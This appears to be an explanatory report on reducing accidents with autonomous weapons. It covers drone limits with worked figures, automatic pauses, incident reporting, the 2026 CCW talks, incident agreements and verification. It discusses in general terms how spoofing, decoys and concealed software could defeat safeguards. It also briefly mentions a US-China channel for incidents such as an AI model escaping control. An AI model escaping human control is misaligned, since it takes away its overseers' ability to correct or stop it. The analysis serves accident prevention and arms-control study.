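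GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the reorganisation simplified some procedures, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO identified this as a risk and did not confirm a case, which is only slightly reassuring because faults can go undetected when tests aren't run.

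In 2026 the office also removed its public reports from its website, although the law requires it to publish its annual reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said the office did this because adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into profiles of American weaknesses. That concern is reasonable for some details, but withholding everything makes it harder for voters and independent experts to press for repairs.

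### Limits on each weapon

Commanders can limit the harm from faults that testing missed by restricting what a drone may attack, where, for how long and how many times.

A limit on target type can rule out whole categories, such as people or unarmoured vehicles. The enemy may exploit it by moving ammunition in civilian vans, and it fails when software mistakes a harvester for a tank. A limit on area keeps the drone away from places nobody has checked, but it lets targets just outside escape, and spoofing can defeat it. A time limit reduces the chance of a drone acting on old information, although refugees can arrive within minutes. A limit on the number of attacks caps the harm one drone can do, but a commander can still launch many drones.

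A hypothetical reusable drone can search for tanks for three hours at 120 kilometres an hour. It can carry four missiles, and its camera covers a strip one kilometre wide. In this example, there is one civilian lorry in every square kilometre, and the software mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a tank. The commander could restrict the drone to a square ten kilometres on each side, a 20-minute search and one missile, or send it out with no limits.

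| | With limits | Without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Distance flown while searching | 40 km | 360 km |
| Civilian lorries examined | About 40 | About 360 |
| Chance of at least one wrong attack | About 4% | About 30% |
| Most wrong attacks possible | 1 | 4 |

These figures assume that the drone never searches the same ground twice and does not use up its missiles on real tanks. The limits reduce the damage the drone can do, but they do not make its software more accurate. If the commander sent out nine limited drones in succession, they would examine as many lorries as one unlimited drone and make about as many mistakes on average. But somebody would have to decide on each launch, and could cancel the rest after learning of a mistake.

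Limiting the number of missiles per drone matters most when many drones share a fault. If a software update caused them to classify every lorry as a tank, each drone would find its first wrong target within about a minute, so a 20-minute time limit would hardly help. A hundred drones carrying one missile each could make 100 wrong attacks, compared with 400 if each carried four.

The time limit helps if the area limit fails. A spoofed drone might leave the square while its software calculated that it was still inside. If its clock still worked, it would have to stop searching after 40 kilometres instead of 360.

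These limits would make each drone less effective militarily. A limited drone could search at most 40% of the square, so covering all of it would take three, while one unlimited drone could do it in 50 minutes. If two tanks were hidden at random in the square, the limited drone would have about a 64% chance of passing over at least one, and it could destroy only one. The unlimited drone could find and attack both.

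### Identification, lost contact and permission to fire

Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems for drones would reduce friendly fire. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones in the air and the enemy has 50. If none of the army's drones can identify itself, only about 5% of the unidentified drones are hostile. If 95% of them can, the hostile share rises to 50%, but a crew that fired at every unidentified drone would still destroy as many friendly drones as enemy ones.

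Transponders add weight and expense, and an enemy may capture one. Codes that expire after a few hours would limit what the enemy gained, but units would have to reload them constantly and could end up without them, as the Patriot crew did in 2003. Senator Ruben Gallego gave Hegseth until June 26, 2026 to explain how the updated directive would prevent autonomous systems from attacking American troops, according to his office.

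A drone needs a safe fallback for when it loses contact and nobody can call off its attack. The strictest rule would make it abandon the attack, but an enemy could then stop an entire fleet by jamming it. A compromise would let the drone finish attacking a target that a person had already marked but forbid it to choose a new one. This would preserve much of the benefit of last-mile autonomy. It could still fail if the drone lost its lock and picked up the wrong object, or if it was spoofed and detected nothing wrong.

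A weapon that holds fire by default does not fire unless somebody authorises it, so confusion or silence should not lead to an attack. However, permission may come too late to stop an incoming missile. People can also remove the safeguard without realising it. Headquarters did this before the second Patriot shootdown by ordering the launchers to ready status. A warning that the battery would fire immediately might have prevented that order.

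### Automatic pauses

A fault can spread through a fleet faster than people notice it. An automatic pause would halt attacks when they exceeded a set rate, much as the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's five-second trading pause interrupted the selling during the 2010 flash crash.

The attack rate that should trigger a pause is hard to choose. Suppose a unit makes an average of four attacks every ten minutes, at random times, and its software checks each ten-minute period separately. If ten attacks triggered a pause, this would happen by chance a little more than once a day. Raising the threshold to 15 would reduce this to about once a year, but would allow five more wrong attacks before the software stopped a real fault. Fighting also comes in bursts, and either threshold would trigger more pauses when it is heavy.

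An enemy could send cheap decoys to trigger a pause, then attack while the defences were not firing. One remedy is to have people approve each shot during a pause instead of stopping all fire. Missile defences might need a much higher threshold for pausing, or an exemption, though an exemption would leave one of the fastest weapons without this safeguard against accidents.

Automatic pauses would also miss some failures. Software that attacked one wrong lorry a day would never exceed the rate that triggers a pause. Jammed drones might be unable to report their attacks or receive the order to stop, so the system could only halt new launches. Limits built into each drone work better here because they don't need a radio link.

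### Reports, fleet-wide stops and repairs

Pooling incident reports can reveal patterns that no single unit would notice. Liang reports that the Senate's draft bill would create a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are worth recording because they reveal dangers before anyone dies. But collecting the reports takes staff time, and an enemy who stole the record would learn where American weapons are weak.

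People may also hide mistakes if they expect punishment. After the McCain collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but did not hold those responsible for developing the software accountable, according to Ding. He thinks military investigators tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. A crew that expects to be blamed for a bad screen has less reason to report problems with it.

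When reports suggest a shared flaw, commanders can order units to stop using every weapon that has it. This prevents the next accident but may take away much of an army's firepower during a battle. If the drones in a fleet ran different software, those without the flaw could keep flying. The order to stop may not reach scattered units, and an enemy could stage an incident to provoke such an order. Gallego raised a related concern when he asked whether the Pentagon had studied how adversaries might cause accidents to turn allies against hosting American forces.

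Repairs can come too late even when engineers understand the fault. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's software had a timing error that grew the longer the system ran. Specialists had already written a fix but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer so long without restarting it.

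After the friendly-fire accidents of 2003, the Defense Science Board called for operators to have more control over Patriot batteries. The military updated the software and changed the displays and controls. The Army also began studying whether operators had been alert enough, but the researchers warned against blaming the operators too much and pointed to flaws in the original concept. Ding thinks the changes left the way the Army buys software largely unchanged.

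The Navy spent $55 million fixing deficiencies in the Aegis system after the Gettysburg shootdown, The Aviationist reports. The article does not specify which deficiencies, so it is unclear whether the fixes resolved the IFF problem. The crew had also missed joint training, which better software would not have provided.

In August 2019, the Navy announced that it would add physical throttles and simpler touch screens to the McCain's navigation system. Ding found no evidence that operators would help with the redesign.

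### Whether a force with limits would lose

Critics of such limits argue that a careful force will lose to one that fires sooner and searches more widely. American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, similarly states that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems.

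The objection is strongest for defence against missiles and large drone raids, where a delay of a few seconds can lead to the loss of a ship. Slow approvals can also be deadly. A September 2026 memo from Hegseth on counter-drone weapons tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. That seems sensible if officials count a software update or a move from a desert base to a city as a material change. Otherwise, they could rely on old test results that don't cover the new risks.

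Many limits on attack drones would reduce military effectiveness much less. Limiting each drone to one attack wouldn't affect single-use drones, and limiting where drones can attack has little effect when commanders already know where the enemy is. If a set of limits reduced each drone's chance of a hit by 10%, an army could make up the loss with about 11% more drones. That is well below independent analysts' estimates of growth in Ukrainian production for 2026. But more drones can't make up for a lost ship, so missile defences need looser limits than drones sent to look for lorries.

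A force without limits also weakens itself by wasting weapons on wrong targets and losing its own aircraft, and it may make its pilots reluctant to fly near its defences. In 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, and an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his jet. Even a commander who cares only about winning has reason to count these effects when comparing a force with limits to one without.

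Ukraine's experience gives some support both to the view that limits on autonomy make drones less effective and to the view that they don't. Its drones account for most Russian targets hit, despite the defence ministry's reported ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. But the ministry has apparently made exceptions and may relax the ban. Armed forces could get better evidence by running an exercise that gives two similar drone units the same mission, one with limits and one without, and counting mistaken attacks as well as hits. Until they do, commanders may underrate limits because they can't see the accidents that limits prevent, only the targets that escape.

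## Agreements between states on autonomous weapons and military incidents

Governments can agree on which weapons they may build or use and on how to behave when something goes wrong. Rules on weapons could prevent some accidents, while agreements on incidents mostly help afterwards, by keeping an accident from leading to fighting.

An imaginary case helps to compare these agreements. A country at peace shoots down an armed drone eight kilometres inside its border. The wreck has no national markings. Two of the country's neighbours are at war with each other, and both deny owning the drone. The Baltic governments have faced similar problems, though the likely owner was often a friendly country.

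### The weapons convention and its consensus rule

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm civilians and soldiers indiscriminately. States add protocols to it for particular weapons, and each state chooses which protocols to accept. Existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

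The Convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can stop a new rule, as the Afghan news agency Khaama Press explains. This strongly favours inaction. If each party had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, the proposal would fail about 72% of the time. In practice, a few military powers object repeatedly and most other states don't.

Consensus also has an advantage, because a protocol that passes has the consent of the countries with the most weapons. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions gave up on consensus and wrote separate treaties in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could also fail to attract the major military powers and lose members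 that feel threatened.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An "instrument" can be a binding protocol or a political statement, so opponents of a treaty could take part without conceding anything. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft from session to session. The experts adopted their final report on September 4, 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

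The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what Russia, the United States and some others weakened or had removed. The final text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design, development or ethics, and it covers only humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, instead of all international law. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but its list of deletions is specific enough to check against the drafts.

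The four deleted terms matter a great deal for preventing accidents. A weapon is predictable if its commander knows roughly where it will go and what it will attack, and reliable if it seldom fails. A reviewer can question a recommendation more easily if the software can explain it. Traceable records let investigators find out what happened, whereas investigators in Zaporizhzhia relied on the chance discovery of an unencrypted computer. Restoring the terms would give negotiators more reason to discuss how reliable a weapon must be, but states would still have to decide the answer, and no test programme can demonstrate very low error rates.

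Restricting the text to humanitarian law limits how far it can address the case of the unidentified drone. Humanitarian law mainly governs how the parties to a war treat each other and civilians. The government that shot the drone down also wants to know whether its neighbour violated its sovereignty and owes it compensation, but other parts of international law largely govern those questions.

### The October vote and the November conference

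On October 29, 2026, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, for a resolution urging negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. A year earlier the committee had passed a similar resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

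Such resolutions aren't binding, and a General Assembly vote in New York doesn't determine what the Convention's parties decide in Geneva. The Convention has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 states have no say in its decisions. A state also risks little by voting for a resolution. By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that had expressed support for negotiating a binding instrument. Seventy of them were parties to the Convention, or about 55% of its membership. That would be enough under majority voting, but the Convention works by consensus.

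The parties held their five-yearly review conference from November 16 until the early hours of November 21. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains that campaigners wanted the negotiations to finish within a year. According to Khaama Press, about 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

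In October, the United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. American diplomats have long argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons and that better technology could spare civilians. Russia also maintains that existing law is enough. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reported that Russia had dragged out the talks in Geneva. LB.ua also listed Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions have matured, and called this a calculated ambiguity.

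The compromise gives a group of experts two years to work on an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Conference president Julien Thöni told reporters that the parties agreed to "develop" the instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, Anews reported. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

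Both descriptions are fair. The experts previously had to list elements and now have to produce an instrument. But the parties will decide on it by consensus, so any state that blocked a binding mandate in 2026 can block a binding protocol in 2028.

### Which weapons rules would prevent accidents

The Red Cross wants states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. One ban would cover weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict or control. This is close to a ban on accident-prone weapons, but its value would depend on how much unpredictability states allowed. If a drone may search 100 square kilometres for tanks, its commander can predict the kind of target but not exactly where or when the drone will attack, and some governments would consider that predictable enough.

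The other ban would cover autonomous weapons that target people. Its main purposes are ethical and humanitarian, since many supporters think a machine should never decide to kill a person. It would also prevent software from mistaking a farmer for a soldier, which may be one of the hardest distinctions to make from camera images. It would not have prevented the deaths in Zaporizhzhia if, as investigators think, the software was searching for propane tanks.

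Since 2021 the Red Cross has also called for limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of autonomous attacks. These limits would probably do the most to reduce the harm from accidents, because they still work when the software is wrong. A requirement for human control would help less than its supporters expect if it only meant that a person had to approve each strike, since people approved the strike on the school in Minab.

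Rules on responsibility serve another aim, justice for victims. They might make commanders more careful, but might also lead crews to hide near misses.

Most of the best-documented accidents would fall outside such a treaty. On USS Gettysburg and in the Minab strike, people decided to fire. A Patriot battery in auto-fire mode might fall within the definition, but governments want to keep automatic missile defences.

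An unidentified drone might not count as autonomous, since many long-range drones fly a preset route to fixed coordinates and don't select targets. Such a drone can cross a border by mistake as easily as one that chooses its own targets, and the country it hits will be just as alarmed. A treaty could help if it led designers to make lost drones come down early in safe places. After a crash, the treaty would offer the government little help in finding the drone's owner or deciding how to respond.

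### How the Incidents at Sea Agreement works

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s shadowing each other at close range. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past the carrier USS Essex. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two navies' leaders signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

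The agreement regulates how ships and aircraft behave but does not limit weapons. Captains must follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and use agreed signals when manoeuvring nearby. They may not aim guns or missile launchers at a passing ship or shine searchlights on its bridge. Pilots may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships or perform aerobatics over them. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of activities on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft. After an incident, the navies exchange information through their naval attachés, and officers meet every year to review complaints.

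The two sides could not agree on a minimum distance between ships, so the text leaves the distance to the captains' judgement. It also keeps disputes among naval officers, who understand the manoeuvres and can discuss them in private.

There is reasonable evidence that the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement helped. US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. During the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours, the US and Soviet fleets had well over 100 ships in the Mediterranean and avoided a serious collision. Annual meetings under the agreement continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Sean Lynn-Jones, an American political scientist, concluded in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that the agreement had made confrontations at sea less dangerous.

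Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the agreement, because relations between the two countries also improved in the early 1970s and there is no second pair of navies for comparison. The agreement did little about submerged submarines, and in 1984 a Soviet one collided with the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. Neither side fired, but a rule against careless manoeuvres cannot prevent a collision that a captain has been ordered to cause.

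The United States and China have a looser version. They set up regular talks on maritime safety in 1998 and agreed on rules for encounters between ships in 2014, adding rules for aircraft a year later. The two militaries met in Shanghai on November 18 to 20, 2026, to review a year under those rules, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Another working group, on crisis communication, had met in Washington earlier that month.

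Agreements between states on military incidents have a mixed record. The United States and China began maritime talks in 1998, but in 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. In 2022 China cancelled the talks in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. If either side can suspend contact to punish the other, the two may not be in contact when tensions are highest.

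### An agreement for autonomous systems, clause by clause

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the 1972 agreement, as a forum for states to share information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning. It could build on existing maritime talks between the United States and China. Specialists call such arrangements confidence-building measures because they help rivals avoid misreading each other without limiting how many weapons either side has. No government has adopted a text. The clauses below combine the notice and consultation provisions of the 1972 agreement with two ideas discussed in Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (2021): marking autonomous systems and keeping them out of certain areas.

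Marking would tell a captain or pilot that a nearby craft may be running on software, so they would know not to rely on signals that only a person would understand. A painted symbol is enough for a slow boat in daylight, but an aircraft needs a radio signal. States would resist a mark that helps an enemy find the drone. The mark could also be wrong, since an operator may switch a drone from remote control to autonomous mode after launch.

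A mark identifying the owner would be more useful in the case of the unidentified drone. If each neighbouring state stamped a registered number on several of its drones' metal parts, investigators might identify the owner within hours. But a state that wanted to blame its enemy could copy the enemy's numbers, so a number would be good evidence only if other evidence, such as the flight path, agreed with it.

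Notification has to work differently from the 1972 version, because no army at war will announce a drone attack days ahead. Armies could instead promise to report when they lose contact with an armed drone. If an operator loses contact 100 kilometres from a neutral border and the drone flies towards it at 180 kilometres an hour, it will cross in about 33 minutes. If the army takes ten minutes to notice the problem and five to reach the right officer, the neighbour has 18 minutes to clear its airspace and send up a jet. An operator may have nothing to report if the drone was designed to fly without contact.

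Notification agreements can easily leave out dangerous incidents. Since 2005, India and Pakistan have had to notify each other before testing ballistic missiles. This requirement did not cover India's accidental launch in 2022, because it involved a cruise missile and was not a test. A call within the hour could not have stopped the missile, but it would have helped Pakistani officers decide whether to retaliate.

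A government could also abuse notices by reporting a deliberate attack as a lost drone. The clause should therefore leave the receiving country free to shoot at the drone. A notice would mainly help that country decide later whether to respond against the drone's owner.

A keep-out area is the easiest clause to write into software. India and Pakistan agreed in 1991 that combat aircraft would stay at least ten kilometres from each other's airspace. A strip that wide would stop many ordinary errors from taking a drone across the border. A crosswind of five metres per second would need 33 minutes to push a drone ten kilometres. Spoofing is harder to guard against, because a drone sent the wrong way at 180 kilometres an hour would cover that distance in just over three minutes. A wider strip would be safer but would also protect more of the enemy's territory. Ukraine would be very unlikely to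 agree to one that put the Russian port of Ust-Luga, near Estonia, off limits.

Keeping drones out of smaller areas around nuclear sites and early-warning radars seems more promising, because both sides gain from leaving these sites alone. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, even through several crises, under an agreement not to attack those facilities. A similar list for drones would have to be limited to sites the enemy already knew about.

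In a consultation after an incident, officers would meet and share a few basic facts, such as when the drone took off, its planned route, the time of last contact and whether it was armed. The country that shot it down would share photographs of the wreck and its radar track. Armies could do this without revealing their targeting software. Consultation would also give a government a reason to wait, since it could tell angry voters that a formal inquiry was under way.

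These arrangements work only if governments take part. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, and China's defence minister declined the Pentagon's request for a call. The dispute stayed diplomatic, but the existing line did not help that day. In the imaginary case, the country at peace would need an agreement with each of its neighbours, and the neighbour that owned the drone would have to prefer admitting it, however awkward, to continuing to deny it. Agreeing in advance on a routine procedure for such admissions might make that choice a little easier.

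### Political promises and the AI alert channel

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and about 60 countries have endorsed it. It is not legally binding. Endorsers say they will test military AI rigorously throughout its life, define its uses clearly and train people to understand its limits, including automation bias. They also commit to safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

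These are largely the measures an engineer would choose to reduce accidents, and they cover decision aids such as Maven as well as weapons, so the Declaration addresses the kinds of accidents on record better than the proposed treaty does. But each country judges its own compliance, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed the Declaration. Following it would make a country's drones less likely to stray, but it contains no procedure for dealing with a drone that strays anyway.

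In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping issued a statement on human control of nuclear decisions. It doesn't cover the software that detects and interprets a possible attack, so a human could still make a decision based on a software error. A year later, the UN General Assembly's First Committee passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States was evidently willing to state the principle to China but not to support a broader UN resolution.

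Donald Trump and Xi apparently extended the idea to conventional war when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Even a written version would restrict little, because the word "major" excludes a single drone crossing a border, and humans were involved in launching every operation that went wrong in the Gulf and the Red Sea.

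Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration in Shenzhen pledging dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

On September 20, 2026, Bessent said Washington had proposed a system for China and the United States to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Within a week, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel, according to Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). In a November 10 speech, Bessent described it as a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China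 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

A week after that speech, the governments had not said publicly what would trigger an alert, who would staff the channel or what would happen next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the threshold is too high, the channel will go unused during small accidents that could escalate, but if it is too low, officers may start to ignore the alerts.

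It isn't clear that the channel would cover drones. Bessent described it as being for incidents involving AI models, which suggests cyberattacks or a model that escapes control. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that the two sides could address AI weapons at later meetings. An officer dealing with a crashed drone would probably not know whether AI was involved. A channel for all serious military incidents, whether or not AI caused them, would avoid that problem.

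### Which promises a rival can check

Cold War arms treaties relied heavily on counting. Satellites could photograph missile silos, and building a new one took months. An observer has much less to count with autonomous weapons, because a software update that takes minutes can let a piloted drone choose its own targets without changing how it looks.

| Promise | What a rival could see | How a state could evade it |
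|---|---|---|
| Keep drones ten kilometres from a border | Radar tracks | Fly below radar, or blame spoofing |
| Mark autonomous drones | Photographs, radio signals and wrecks | Change the drone's mode after launch |
| Report lost drones | Whether a message came before the drone did | Stay silent and hope nobody notices |
| Forbid software to target people | Code from captured drones | Encrypt the code or load another version |
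| Keep a person in control of every attack | Almost nothing from outside | Say afterwards that somebody approved it |

The promises near the top resemble those in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. That agreement needed no inspectors because captains could see for themselves whether the other navy was complying. A captain who broke the rules gained little and could expect the same treatment in return. A ban on autonomous targeting would be harder to sustain because cheating is hard to detect and could bring a large military advantage under heavy jamming.

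Inspections could help in peacetime. If a country had secretly loaded forbidden software onto 5% of its drones, inspectors who examined 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But they would need access to the code, which most armies consider secret, and an army could install the forbidden software after they left.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a way around part of this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Armies would keep a sealed record of each attack and give an international body only a cryptographic hash of it. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing the file almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody can work out the file's contents from it. In a dispute, the army would open the record, and the body could confirm that nobody had altered it since the day of the attack.

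The method proves that a record is unchanged, but not that it was true when it was written. An army could record that an officer approved an attack when software had chosen the target. Cameras and time-stamped commands would make a false record harder to produce, but an army could still fake one or leave some attacks unrecorded.

Sealed records would give the country with the unidentified drone somewhat better evidence. If the owner had filed a hash of the flight plan before launch, it could later reveal that one plan to show that the drone was heading for a refinery far from the border. The other neighbour would find it harder to clear itself, because proving that the drone was not its own could mean revealing every launch it made that night. An owner that had deliberately sent the drone across the border could have filed a false plan, so the government would still have to compare the plan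 with its own radar tracks and the wreck.
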